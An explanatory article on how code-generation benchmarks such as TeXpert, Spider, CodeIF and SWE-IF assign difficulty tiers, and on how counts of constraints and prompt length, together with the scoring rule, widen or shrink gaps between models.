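# Difficulty tiers in code-generation benchmarks: what constraint counts and prompt length reveal about model capability

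## Difficulty tiers and what a gap between models means

A code-generation benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks and a procedure for grading the answers. Researchers give the same tasks to several language models and compare how many each model completes. Many benchmarks sort their tasks into difficulty tiers, such as simple, average and hard. Readers tend to look at the hard tier first, because strong models often score close to 100% on the simple tier and differ visibly only on the harder ones.

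*TeXpert* (Kale and Nadadur, 2025) collects 440 requests for code in LaTeX, a typesetting language many scientists use to write papers. One Simple request is for a document with a block of centred text and a block of justified text. One Hard request is for a research paper with a title page, author names, an abstract, keywords, a table of contents and several sections. The paper must also contain a three-by-three table, with lists in the second column and figures with bold captions in the last. Every page except the first needs a footer with a signature image. The paper also needs an appendix containing a table whose header row is one merged cell, and a custom bibliography at the end.

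The Hard request is about five times as long as the Simple one (442 characters against 86) and has about a dozen requirements instead of two. Plain LaTeX can centre and justify text, but inserting an image takes an extra package, usually graphicx, and most authors would load another to control the footer. The Hard request also takes more knowledge. For example, LaTeX's ordinary figure environment does not work inside a table cell, so a model that uses the usual code for a captioned figure there will cause an error.

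From the benchmark's Simple tier to its Hard tier, the average request grows from 116 to 558 characters, the average number of LaTeX commands from 11 to 86, and the average number of extra packages from 0.5 to 6.6. Scores fall steeply over the same range. The best of the nine models, all released in 2023 or 2024, passed 17.5% of the Hard requests. The scores alone do not show which of these increases caused the fall.

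### From a prompt to a success rate

A test run starts with a prompt, which contains the task and usually some general instructions. Kale and Nadadur told each model to follow every small instruction and return only LaTeX code. The model writes an answer, a script extracts the code, and a grader decides whether the code is right.

For ordinary programs, the grader is a set of tests. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. In one problem, the model has to write a function that adds one to every number in a list. The grader runs the function in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty or malicious code can do no harm, and checks, for example, that the list 1, 2, 3 returns 2, 3, 4. The function has to pass every test to count as correct.

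Benchmarks based on real software projects work in much the same way. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The model receives a problem description and the project's code, and has to write a fix without seeing the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, while others check that existing features still work. The fix must pass all of them to count as a success, as OpenAI explains in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

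LaTeX is harder to test like this because many documents can satisfy one request. Kale and Nadadur instead used a second language model, an LLM judge, to compare the code with the request. The judge, GPT-4o, checked for five types of error: no usable answer, invalid syntax, unmet requirements, package problems, and faulty layout or cross-references. An output with any of these errors failed the task. DeepSeek V3 judged the outputs of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so that no model graded outputs from its own family.

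The success rate is the share of tasks that a model completes correctly. Its usual form is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over all tasks. Chen and colleagues treated it as one case of pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. They estimated pass@k by making *n* attempts at each task and counting the number *c* that were correct:

$$\text{pass@}k = \text{average over tasks of } \left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

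The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts, drawn at random from the *n*, are all wrong. For *k* = 1 it equals (*n* − *c*)/*n*, so pass@1 is *c*/*n* averaged over tasks. If 34 out of 200 attempts at a task succeed, that task contributes 0.17. Other evaluations make only one attempt per task, so each task contributes either 0 or 1. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) did this with greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely next token.

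A model's chance of solving a problem can vary widely within one benchmark. Chen and colleagues reported the chance that a single attempt by Codex, an early OpenAI code model, would solve each of three HumanEval problems. The chance was 0.9 for adding one to each number in a list, 0.17 for summing the odd numbers in the even positions of a list, and 0.005 for undoing a simple scrambling of letters.

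### Where tier labels come from

Benchmark designers base difficulty labels on three kinds of evidence. Some count features of the task, as Kale and Nadadur did with characters, commands, packages and formatting instructions. Some use people's ratings of difficulty or the time people need for a task. Others use model failures. In *AutoCodeBench*, Chou, Liu and colleagues (2026) had one modest model try each problem ten times. They labelled a problem hard if no attempt succeeded, medium if one to five did, and easy if more than five did.

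Question writers' difficulty labels can disagree with estimates based on models' answers. GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, includes labels from its question writers. NIST, the US standards agency, estimated the questions' difficulty from the answers of 22 language models. According to NIST's *New Report* of February 2026, these estimates were only weakly related to the writers' labels. People and models may find different questions hard, or the writers may have misjudged the difficulty even for people.

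### The gap, and two ways to score an output

The gap between two models is the difference between their success rates on the same tasks, in percentage points. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on 99 problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, with 33 from each of the site's three difficulty tiers. Each model attempted the problems in seven programming languages. OpenAI's gpt-6-astra passed 100% of the Easy problems, 100% of the Medium and 99% of the Hard, while the older and smaller gpt-5.4-mini passed 99%, 94% and 73%. The gap therefore widens from 1 point on Easy problems to 6 on Medium and 26 on Hard.

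The size of the gap between models also depends on how the grader scores partial success. Suppose a LaTeX request sets five constraints: a three-by-three table, a list in the second column, a bold caption, a bibliography, and a footer on every page but the first. If a model's code meets the first four but prints the footer on the first page too, it scores 0 under all-or-nothing grading and 80% under per-constraint grading.

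The two scores can be far apart over a whole benchmark. *CIFE* (Gunnu, Guttula and Patel, 2025) paired 1,000 Python tasks with an average of seven constraints each. Strong models met more than 90% of the constraints but met all of them on only 39–66% of the tasks.

The choice of score also changes the gap between models. *OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents, which are models that work through a software project in many steps, on about 33 requirements per task. Claude Opus 4.5 met 85.6% of the requirements and MiniMax-M2 met 80.3%, a gap of 5.3 points. On the all-or-nothing score, which counts a task only if every requirement is met, they reached 28.1% and 9.8%, a gap of 18.3 points. Both scores used the same outputs and judges, so the extra 13 points come entirely from the scoring rule.

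Papers use the abbreviation CSR for different scores. Gunnu and colleagues use it for the all-or-nothing score, as does *CodeIF* (2025), an earlier benchmark of the same kind, but Ding and colleagues use it for the per-constraint score. Papers also average the per-constraint score differently. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) reports the share of all instructions that the model followed, so prompts with more instructions carry more weight. Gunnu and colleagues calculate the share for each task, then average the tasks equally.

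TeXpert gives no partial credit. A response to the Hard request above that gets everything right except the footer counts as a failure.

### Three claims from one result

Suppose that model A beats model B on a hard tier. A reader might use the result to support any of these claims:

1. A and B scored differently on these tasks.
2. A and B would score differently on similar tasks.
3. A and B differ in ability, the underlying skill that the benchmark's designers want to measure.

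An accurate record is enough to show that a model failed these tasks, but it can still mislead readers about what the model can do. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. Experienced engineers found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. For one problem, the tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. Failing such a task is poor evidence that a model could not repair the software.

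Extending the result to similar tasks requires allowing for chance in which tasks the benchmark contains. NIST calls performance on the fixed set of questions benchmark accuracy, and performance on the wider population of similar questions generalized accuracy. The margin of error is larger for generalized accuracy, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

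The 26-point gap that Rua and colleagues found applies most directly to Hard problems like the ones they tested, and LeetCode's other Hard problems might give a different figure. They wanted to compare the speed of generated programs, so from 227 eligible Hard problems they kept the 33 with the largest ratio between slow and fast human solutions. Running every problem in seven languages yields 231 results per tier, but these come from only 33 different problems.

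Claiming that one model is more capable than another goes further than reporting a gap in their scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) opens by complaining that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were the same as general capabilities. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Validity* illustrates the problem with an imaginary coding benchmark whose rankings barely change between runs. Its tasks come from a popular tutorial site, and the top models are the ones that had the site in their training data. Adding more tasks from that site would make the scores more precise, but they would still measure memorization.

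In that example, exposure to the site is a confounder. For tiered benchmarks, a confounder is a factor that changes along with the tier and also affects the score, so that readers mistake its effect for the effect of difficulty. Stanford AIMS Lab describes the general problem with a simple equation for the result of model *i* on task *j*:

$$Y_{ij} = \lambda_j\theta_i + \gamma_j N_i + z_{ij}$$

Here θ is the ability of interest and *N* is some other trait of the model, such as how well it copes with long prompts. The weights λ and γ express how strongly the task depends on each, and *z* covers whatever is peculiar to that model on that task. Subtracting model B's result from model A's gives the gap on one task:

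$$Y_{Aj} - Y_{Bj} = \lambda_j(\theta_A - \theta_B) + \gamma_j(N_A - N_B) + (z_{Aj} - z_{Bj})$$

The equation shows the problem, although real pass-or-fail results are not linear. If harder tiers have longer prompts, γ rises with the tier, and the gap can widen even when the two models have the same ability. For example, two models might know LaTeX equally well, but one might tend to drop instructions from long requests. They would tie on TeXpert's Simple tier, but the one that drops instructions would score lower on the Hard tier, and a reader could easily conclude that it knew less about advanced LaTeX.

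Designers can measure prompt length, so they can hold it constant or vary it independently of the rest of the task. TeXpert's tier rules instead make length, commands and packages increase together. An unmeasured trait is a bigger problem because a single benchmark cannot separate it from ability. Bean and colleagues warn that complicated instructions may lower weaker models' scores disproportionately, which would widen the gaps between models on tasks labeled hard. They recommend testing such secondary skills separately, for instance by checking whether a model can produce the required format on an easy task.

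Scores on a hard tier can disagree sharply with other evidence about the same models. In *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tested six models on four benchmarks, including the hard subset of BigCodeBench, which has 148 Python tasks that use external libraries. Llama-3.3-70B passed 47 of those tasks and Claude Sonnet 4 passed 39, a gap of 5.4 percentage points. Claude did better on the other three benchmarks, including LiveCodeBench, where it passed 121 of 175 tasks and Llama passed 75.

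Sharifloo and colleagues then examined the hard tasks that Llama solved and other models failed. Llama had often followed the prompt literally, whereas stronger models added sensible assumptions that the tests did not allow. In one task, Claude skipped the network and broadcast addresses in a range of IP addresses, which is standard practice, while Llama went through every address as the prompt asked. Llama scored higher on these 148 tasks, but its eight-task lead might not recur on a new set. Even if it did, it would at least partly reflect how literally the two models interpret prompts.

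Whether a factor counts as a confounder depends on the ability being measured. For someone who needs code to a strict specification, doing exactly what the prompt asks is part of programming ability. Similarly, a publisher that wants a model to turn long formatting guides into LaTeX has good reason to treat handling long requests as part of the skill. But a researcher who wants to know which model is better at LaTeX tables needs to separate the two, using a comparison in which the tables get harder while the requests stay the same length.

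## How designers count commands, packages and constraints to set tiers

A count rule sets a task's tier by counting visible features, such as the clauses in a database query or the packages in a document. An influential early rule comes from *Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), a benchmark for SQL, the standard language for retrieving data from databases. *Spider* pairs each of its 10,181 questions about 200 databases with a correct SQL query. A model has to write the query from the question and a description of the database's tables. To see how accuracy changed with the type of query, Yu and colleagues sorted the queries into four levels: easy, medium, hard and extra hard.

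### Spider's rule, step by step

The level depends on the correct query, which human annotators wrote, and not on the wording of the question. Yu and colleagues explain the rule mostly through examples. Queries with more SQL keywords are harder, and a query that contains another query inside it (a nested query) is at least hard. Yi and Chen (2023), in *Decoupling SQL Query Hardness Parsing for Text-to-SQL*, spell the rule out as three counts:

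- *A* is the number of WHERE, GROUP BY and ORDER BY clauses, which filter, group and sort the data. It goes up by one for each table after the first, and by one if the query limits the number of results.
- *B* is the number of nested queries.
- *O* goes up by one for each of the following that the query has more than one of: output columns, filter conditions, grouping columns, and aggregate functions such as COUNT or AVG.

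The conditions for medium and hard overlap, so a query gets the first level in the table whose condition it meets.

| Level | Condition |
|---|---|
| Easy | *A* ≤ 1, *B* = 0 and *O* = 0 |
| Medium | *B* = 0, and either *A* ≤ 1 with *O* ≤ 2, or *A* ≤ 2 with *O* ≤ 1 |
| Hard | *B* = 0, and either *A* is 2 or 3 with *O* ≤ 2, or *O* > 2 with *A* ≤ 1 or *A* = 3; or else *B* = 1, *A* ≤ 1 and *O* = 0 |
| Extra hard | Everything else |

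The correct query for counting cars with more than four cylinders is `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM cars_data WHERE cylinders > 4`. It has one WHERE clause and one table, so *A* = 1, and no nested query, so *B* = 0. It has only one output column, one condition and one aggregate function, so *O* = 0. These values put the query in the easy tier.

In a second example, the question is which European countries have at least three car manufacturers. The correct query combines three tables (countries, continents and car makers), filters for Europe, groups the rows by country and keeps the groups with three or more makers. The WHERE and GROUP BY clauses each add one to *A*, and the two extra tables add two, so *A* = 4. Both *B* and *O* are 0. The hard level stops at *A* = 3, so this query is extra hard, although Yu and colleagues print it as their example of a hard query.

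The extra-hard example is also a borderline case. It asks for the average life expectancy in countries where English is not an official language. The outer query has one table, one WHERE clause and one nested query, so *A* = 1 and *B* = 1. The nested query contains two filter conditions. If these count towards *O*, the query is extra hard, but if only the outer query's conditions count, it is hard. A published script settles such questions, which a verbal description of a counting rule can easily leave open.

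### What the counts leave out

Accuracy fell from level to level in Yu and colleagues' tests. TypeSQL, the strongest model when the training data included questions about the same databases, got 47.5% of easy queries right, 38.4% of medium, 24.1% of hard and 14.4% of extra hard. Part of that fall came from TypeSQL's design. It filled in the blanks of fixed query structures that did not allow nesting, so it could not get any nested query right, and the rule puts all nested queries in the top two levels. The accuracy gaps between levels could be much smaller for a model that can write any SQL.

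The rule also does not account for the database, so two queries with identical counts get the same level whether the database has two tables or twenty. Yu and colleagues found that accuracy was lower on databases with more foreign keys, which are links between tables. A larger, more connected database gives the model more tables and columns to choose from, even when the correct query is short.

In *SQLSpace*, Srikanth, Bursztyn and colleagues (2025) object more broadly that Spider's labels are the same for every model, although the tasks that are hard differ from model to model. They instead used language models to describe SQL tasks and turn the descriptions into 187 yes-or-no properties, such as whether the query contains a nested query or the question is vague. They then grouped 2,568 tasks from Spider and BIRD, a later SQL benchmark, into 14 clusters based on these properties and measured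 the accuracy of 13 models on each cluster.

The same tasks can differ in difficulty even for two models from the same family. On one cluster of 148 tasks, the programming model code-gemma-7b scored 87.8% and the general-purpose gemma-7b scored 70.3%. On another cluster of 87 tasks, the order reversed, with code-gemma-7b at 51.7% and gemma-7b at 64.4%. The second cluster was thus 36 points harder than the first for code-gemma-7b but only 6 points harder for gemma-7b, so no single difficulty label can describe it well for both models.

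The exact clusters may be unreliable. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 250 yes-or-no judgements made by a language model and found that only 73% were correct. The second cluster is also small enough that chance could explain part of the reversal.

Of the 187 properties, 121 concern the question and its relation to the database, which a count of SQL clauses cannot measure. Srikanth and colleagues tested whether wording matters by having a language model rewrite questions that the tested model would probably get wrong. The correct query stayed the same, and so did any count of its parts. One rewrite raised code-gemma-7b's accuracy on BIRD from 31.2% to 31.9%. With three rewrites, and credit if any of them led to a correct query, accuracy reached 37.7%, but some of that gain comes from having three tries. On this evidence, rewording alone made only a small difference.

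### How TeXpert assigns its tiers

Kale and Nadadur applied the counting approach to LaTeX. To keep the benchmark focused on scientific documents, they began with a list of commands drawn from the documentation of Overleaf, an online LaTeX editor, and from 25 documents in each of two collections of journal templates. They extracted the commands with a script and checked them by hand.

The result was a list of 319 "atomic" commands. An atomic command is the smallest unit that does something by itself, usually a backslash followed by a keyword, such as `\textbf` for bold text. The list contains 86 commands for text formatting, 83 for equations and symbols, 75 for document structure, 39 for citations and references, and 36 for tables and figures.

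Kale and Nadadur then produced the requests, partly by hand and partly with a language model, from tasks that these commands could solve. They made the requests gradually more complex by asking for more commands, document parts and packages. Finally, they read all 440 requests to check that each was clear and fitted its tier.

Four thresholds define the tiers, and the table shows them beside the averages that Kale and Nadadur measured. The paper does not define the figure after the ± sign, but by convention it would be the standard deviation, which measures how widely values spread around their average.

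| Feature | | Simple (250 tasks) | Average (150 tasks) | Hard (40 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters in the request | Threshold | under 200 | 200–500 | 500 or more |
| | Measured | 115.8 ± 24 | 299.1 ± 85.7 | 558.4 ± 216.7 |
| LaTeX commands | Threshold | 10–20 | 12–80 | 80 or more |
| | Measured | 10.9 ± 7.2 | 51.2 ± 29.2 | 85.9 ± 31.0 |
| Extra packages | Threshold | under 2 | 2–5 | 5 or more |
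| | Measured | 0.5 ± 0.8 | 3.6 ± 2.4 | 6.6 ± 2.0 |
| Specific formatting instructions | Threshold | under 2 | 2–5 | 5 or more |
| | Measured | not reported | not reported | not reported |

Some of the ranges overlap. A request that needs 15 commands fits the command range for both Simple and Average, and one that needs five packages fits the package range for both Average and Hard. A request that needs fewer than 10 commands doesn't fit any tier's command range.

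The features can also place the same request in different tiers. "Typeset the periodic table with each group in its own colour" is short enough for the Simple tier, but the answer has to colour more than a hundred cells. If each cell takes a command, the request belongs in the Hard tier. The paper gives no rule for such conflicts, so the person checking the request has to decide.

### Do the labels follow the thresholds?

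Kale and Nadadur's own example of a Hard request is 442 characters long, below the 500-character threshold, so by length it belongs in the Average tier. The other three features may have outweighed its length, in which case the length threshold is not a strict requirement.

The published averages allow a broader check, without looking at any individual request. If all the values in a group lie between a minimum *m* and a maximum *M*, their average μ limits how widely they can spread. For every value *x* in the range, neither *M* − *x* nor *x* − *m* is negative, so their product is not negative either:

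$$(M - x)(x - m) \ge 0$$

Multiplying this out and averaging over the whole group gives an upper limit on the average of *x*². Subtracting μ² then gives a limit on the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation:

$$\text{variance} \le (M - \mu)(\mu - m)$$

Simple requests should need 10 to 20 commands. Kale and Nadadur report an average of 10.9 and a standard deviation of 7.2, which is about two and a half times the maximum possible for that range and average. The spread is widest when 91% of requests need exactly 10 commands and 9% need exactly 20. The variance is then (20 − 10.9) × (10.9 − 10) = 8.19, which gives a standard deviation of about 2.9.

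The same calculation works for the other features with a fixed range:

| Tier and feature | Allowed range | Average | Largest possible standard deviation | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, commands | 10–20 | 10.9 | 2.9 | 7.2 |
| Simple, packages | 0–1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Average, characters | 200–500 | 299.1 | 141.1 | 85.7 |
| Average, commands | 12–80 | 51.2 | 33.6 | 29.2 |
| Average, packages | 2–5 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 |

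Three of the five rows don't fit the tier thresholds if the figures are standard deviations of the features those thresholds refer to. In that case, at least one Simple request needs two or more packages, and at least one Average request needs fewer than two packages or more than five. Also, either some Simple requests need fewer than 10 commands, or at least one needs 69 or more.

A count of fewer than 10 commands is much more likely. A bare answer to the Simple request for centred and justified text needs only five, half the minimum: `\documentclass`, `\begin{document}`, `\begin{center}`, `\end{center}` and `\end{document}`. Justification needs no command because LaTeX justifies ordinary text by default.

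The Hard tier has no maximum, so the formula does not directly apply, but having only 40 tasks also limits the spread. If every Hard request needed at least 80 commands, an average of 85.9 and a standard deviation of 31.0 would be barely possible, but only with one request needing more than 270 and the other 39 averaging about 81. A good number of Hard requests probably need fewer than 80.

The mismatch between the thresholds and the averages may not be an error. A request written in English contains no LaTeX commands, so designers have to count them in an answer, and different answers to the same request use different numbers of commands. Kale and Nadadur may have applied the thresholds to the commands they expected a task to need, then calculated the averages from code that models generated. A model that loads three packages by default would raise the package count of a Simple request without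 making the request harder.

Alternatively, the figures after the ± sign may not be standard deviations. If they were variances, the Simple command count would pass, since 7.2 is below 8.19, but both package counts would still fail. If they were standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an average and are smaller than standard deviations, the mismatch would be worse because the true spread would be even wider.

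It is also unclear whether repeated commands count. Kale and Nadadur say they used more distinct commands in harder tasks. If the thresholds refer to distinct commands, a Hard request would need at least a quarter of the 319 listed commands, which seems like a lot for one document. If every use counts, a long bulleted list could push a document over 80 by repeating `\item`.

The tiers still separate smaller requests from larger ones overall, because every measured average rises from Simple to Average to Hard. But a particular Hard request does not necessarily have 500 characters or need 80 commands. The labels seem to reflect the researchers' judgement as well as the counts.

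### Features that rise together

Even if every label followed the rule exactly, the tiers could not show which feature makes a request hard, because the thresholds for all four rise together. An uncounted factor, such as how rare the required commands are in training data, could also explain a fall in scores.

A simple model makes the problem concrete. Suppose a model's success rate *s* in each tier depends on the tier's average number of characters *L*, commands *C*, packages *P* and formatting instructions *F*:

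$$s = a - b_1L - b_2C - b_3P - b_4F$$

To work out how much each feature matters, a researcher has to find five unknowns, *a* and the four *b*s, but the three tiers give only three equations. Infinitely many solutions therefore fit the scores equally well, including one in which length has no effect and another in which packages have no effect. Testing more models does not help, because each new model adds three scores and five unknowns.

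Kale and Nadadur take the steep drop on Hard requests as evidence of a threshold in the number and complexity of instructions, somewhere between the averages of the Average and Hard tiers. But three averages cannot distinguish a sudden threshold from a decline that gradually gets steeper, or show whether the number of instructions causes the drop.

Results for individual requests would help more, since features vary within each tier. A researcher could compare long and short requests in the Average tier that need about the same number of packages. Better still, designers could write requests whose length doesn't match the number of commands they need. The periodic-table request, for example, is short but needs many commands. A request to set three supplied paragraphs in bold is long but needs few. If a model fails short requests that need many commands but passes long ones that need few,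 length is probably not its main problem.

### Counting constraints instead of commands

Benchmarks that test whether models follow coding instructions often count the constraints in the prompt. Designers can do this without looking at an answer, which avoids one of TeXpert's problems. *CodeIF* has 600 easy and 600 hard tasks in Java, Python, Go and C++. Each task comes with a list of instructions, such as a maximum line length, a required variable name or a ban on if statements. GPT-4 wrote the lists using templates and about 20 worked examples.

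The hard tasks are meant to have longer and more intricate lists of instructions, but the paper gives no cut-off. Hard tasks average 13.80 instructions and easy tasks 11.99, a difference of only 15%. The mix of instructions is also nearly the same in both tiers. The benchmark sorts them into eight categories, including variables, functions and classes, and no category's share differs by more than one percentage point between the tiers.

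Scores drop by more than this small difference might suggest. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o met every instruction on 44.1% of easy tasks and 32.5% of hard ones. Hard tasks have more instructions, which give a model more chances to make a mistake, so this all-or-nothing score should fall somewhat. But the per-constraint score also fell, from 79.2% to 70.2%, which suggests that the extra instructions were harder than the rest or made the others harder to follow.

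The mix of programming languages explains almost none of the drop. The hard tier has slightly more Python tasks and slightly fewer Go tasks, and some models do worse in Python. Applying DeepSeek-V3's overall score in each language to the two tiers' language mixes predicts a fall of about 0.2 points in its all-or-nothing score, but the actual fall was 10.9 points. The hard tier may have harder programming tasks or harder instructions within each category, or its longer lists may cause interference between instructions. CodeIF cannot separate these explanations because its easy and hard tiers contain different tasks.

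*A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025) removes one of these explanations by building harder tasks out of easier ones. Its benchmark, MultiCodeIF, starts with a programming task that has one constraint, such as using a particular data structure. A language model then rewrites the task to add one constraint at a time until there are four. A level-four task therefore poses the same underlying problem as the level-one task it came from, with three more constraints.

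On tasks about data structures, GPT-4o met all the constraints 54.5% of the time at level one, 35.2% at level two, 26.1% at level three and 18.8% at level four. Its per-constraint score fell more slowly, from 54.5% to 42.4%. Harder tiers do not always widen the gap between models. The small model Qwen3-1.7B met all the constraints 41.8% of the time at level one and 10.9% at level four, and GPT-4o's lead over it shrank from 12.7 points to 7.9.

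Adding a constraint can sometimes help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's per-constraint score rose from 50.3% at level one to 51.8% at level two. The paper suggests that a second constraint can make a vague task clearer. The rise is small enough to be chance, but the explanation is plausible, because telling a programmer which operations a data structure must support also hints at how to build it.

This design still doesn't fully isolate the number of constraints, because the rewritten prompts also get longer at each level and the type of constraint can change. For example, a task might first require a certain data structure, then certain operations on it, then a maximum size. If the maximum size is the hardest requirement, scores will drop at level three for a reason other than the number of constraints.

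In the benchmark's single-constraint tasks, difficulty depends heavily on the type of constraint. Six models averaged about 74% success on constraints on the programming environment, such as the language or library, but only about a third on code quality constraints, such as readability. Counting constraints gives both types the same weight. The gap also varies by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 scored almost the same on environment constraints (74.8% and 75.7%), but on code quality Claude scored 67.0% and DeepSeek-R1 only 27.0%. Adding a readability requirement would therefore increase a task's difficulty much more for DeepSeek-R1 than for Claude.

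### The case for count rules

Despite these weaknesses, count rules have practical advantages. A script can label thousands of tasks in minutes, without paying experts or running a model. OpenDCAI's *SQLComponentClassifier* (2025), a tool for labelling SQL data, still works this way, seven years after Spider. It counts the components of a query and compares the total with thresholds that the user supplies. Two projects with different thresholds can therefore give the same query different labels, but each project can explain exactly why it assigned its label.

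Count rules are also easy to explain and to act on. If a model does badly on queries with several tables, a developer knows what kind of training examples to add. Yi and Chen used one model to predict a query's Spider difficulty level from the question, then passed the question to a model trained for that level. The system reached 84.7% accuracy on Spider's development set with models of no more than 3 billion parameters.

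Whether others can reproduce the labels, as they can in principle, depends on how carefully the designers publish the rule. Yi and Chen's written version appears to contain a slip, because taken literally it rates a query with *A* = 2 and *O* = 3 as extra hard, but only as hard if another clause raises *A* to 3. Designers can prevent such errors by releasing the counting script and the counts for each task. TeXpert's readers could then see whether the 7.2 is a misprint, a different way of counting or a sign of mislabelled requests.

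The most important advantage of counting is that the labels do not depend on how any model performs. AutoCodeBench's labels depend on one model's failures, so a different model would have produced different tiers. With a count rule, designers can fix the tiers before testing any model. Researchers can then compare a model from 2018 with one from 2026 on the same tiers, even if the hard tier is no longer difficult for the newer one. This is an advantage of the static labels that Srikanth and colleagues criticise.

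## How the number of constraints changes the gap between models

Fixed tiers let researchers compare two models on the same tasks for years. But if harder tiers contain more constraints, the gap between the models can grow from tier to tier even when each model's skill at individual constraints stays the same.

### Compounding

Suppose a model meets each constraint with probability *p*, and its success on one constraint has no bearing on the others. It then meets two constraints with probability *p* × *p*, and all *k* constraints with probability

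$$S(k) = p^k$$

Under all-or-nothing grading, *S*(*k*) is the model's success rate on tasks with *k* constraints. Compounding is the fall in this rate as *k* grows.

In the table below, model A meets each constraint 98% of the time and model B 95% of the time. The gaps are calculated from the unrounded rates.

| Constraints | Model A | Model B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% | 95.0% | 3.0 |
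| 2 | 96.0% | 90.3% | 5.8 |
| 5 | 90.4% | 77.4% | 13.0 |
| 10 | 81.7% | 59.9% | 21.8 |
| 20 | 66.8% | 35.8% | 30.9 |
| 30 | 54.5% | 21.5% | 33.1 |
| 50 | 36.4% | 7.7% | 28.7 |
| 80 | 19.9% | 1.7% | 18.2 |

As the number of constraints grows, the gap between the same two models rises from 3 points to 33 and then falls. With enough constraints, both models fail almost every task and the gap approaches zero.

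Some benchmarks build this effect into their tiers. *IntentCoding* (2026) introduced CodeConstraints, which sets a task's level by the number of constraints in the prompt, from two to four. A program has to meet all of them to count as correct. Models A and B would be 6 points apart at level two and 11 points apart at level four. TeXpert covers a wider range, from two requirements in its sample Simple request to about a dozen in its sample Hard request. A and B would be 6 points apart on the Simple request and 24 points apart on the Hard one.

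Compounding also means that a model can meet most individual constraints and still score low on a hard tier. The best model on TeXpert passed 17.5% of the Hard requests. If every request had 12 independent constraints, a model that met each of them 86.5% of the time would get about that score.

### Where the gap is widest

Let *a* and *b* be the two models' success rates on a single constraint, with *a* greater than *b*. The gap at *k* constraints is

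$$G(k) = a^k - b^k$$

To find the maximum, treat *k* as a continuous number and set the derivative to zero:

$$a^k \ln a - b^k \ln b = 0$$

Rearranging gives (*a*/*b*)^*k* = ln *b* / ln *a*, and taking logarithms of both sides gives the number of constraints at which the gap is widest:

$$k^* = \frac{\ln(\ln b / \ln a)}{\ln a - \ln b}$$

For 0.98 and 0.95, *k*\* is 29.97, so the widest gap is at 30 constraints.

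The size of the widest gap depends only on the ratio *r* = ln *b* / ln *a*. Substituting *k*\* into the formula for the gap gives

$$G(k^*) = r^{-1/(r-1)}\left(1 - \frac{1}{r}\right)$$

When both models rarely fail, *r* is close to the ratio of their failure rates. Model B fails 5% of the time and model A 2%, so the ratio is 2.5, while *r* is 2.54. Two much better models, with success rates of 99.8% and 99.5%, have nearly the same ratio. Their gap also peaks at about 33 points, but not until about 305 constraints. A benchmark designer can therefore produce a 30-point gap between two nearly perfect models by making the lists long enough.

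Logarithms remove the effect of list length. Since ln(*p*^*k*) = *k* ln *p*, the *k* cancels when one model's log success rate is divided by the other's:

$$\frac{\ln b^k}{\ln a^k} = \frac{\ln b}{\ln a} = r$$

For models A and B, the ratio is 2.54 at one constraint, at 30 and at 80. This gives a simple test for real data. If compounding alone widens a gap, the ratio of the log success rates should stay the same as constraints are added. (Item response theory uses a related transformation, the logit scale.)

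### Testing the formula on real coding tasks

*SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou et al., 2026) added one to five instructions to existing Python tasks and tested 31 models. The instructions came from a list of 30 that includes a maximum line length, a limit on the number of branches in a function, and a particular style of documentation. A program checks whether the code follows each one. The list excludes instructions that were too easy, including those that Gemini 2.5 Flash followed more than 90% of the time without writing worse code.

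For each task, the 30 instructions were shuffled, and a language model went through the list and kept those that were relevant and compatible. The table shows the share of the 1,140 BigCodeBench tasks on which each of four models met every instruction when all were given in one prompt. The log ratio is the weaker model's log success rate divided by the stronger model's, where the stronger model is the one that did better at five instructions.

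| Instructions | o4 mini | Kimi K2 | Gap | Log ratio | Claude 4 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gap | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.8% | 85.0% | −0.2 | 0.99 | 88.8% | 81.7% | 7.1 | 1.70 |
| 2 | 70.8% | 68.9% | 1.9 | 1.08 | 76.3% | 61.1% | 15.3 | 1.83 |
| 3 | 57.1% | 53.7% | 3.4 | 1.11 | 64.2% | 43.7% | 20.5 | 1.87 |
| 4 | 48.0% | 41.2% | 6.8 | 1.21 | 53.0% | 30.5% | 22.5 | 1.87 |
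| 5 | 41.3% | 30.2% | 11.1 | 1.36 | 46.8% | 25.7% | 21.1 | 1.79 |

The gap between Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Flash triples from 7 points with one instruction to 21 points with five. Compounding explains most of this increase. Raising each model's single-instruction success rate to the fifth power predicts a gap of 19 points, and the ratio of the logs of the two models' success rates stays between 1.7 and 1.9.

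The formula does not explain the gap between OpenAI's o4 mini and Moonshot's Kimi K2. Their rates with one instruction are almost identical, so it predicts about 44% for both with five instructions. o4 mini came close, at 41.3%, but Kimi K2 reached only 30.2%. With 1,140 tasks, an 11-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

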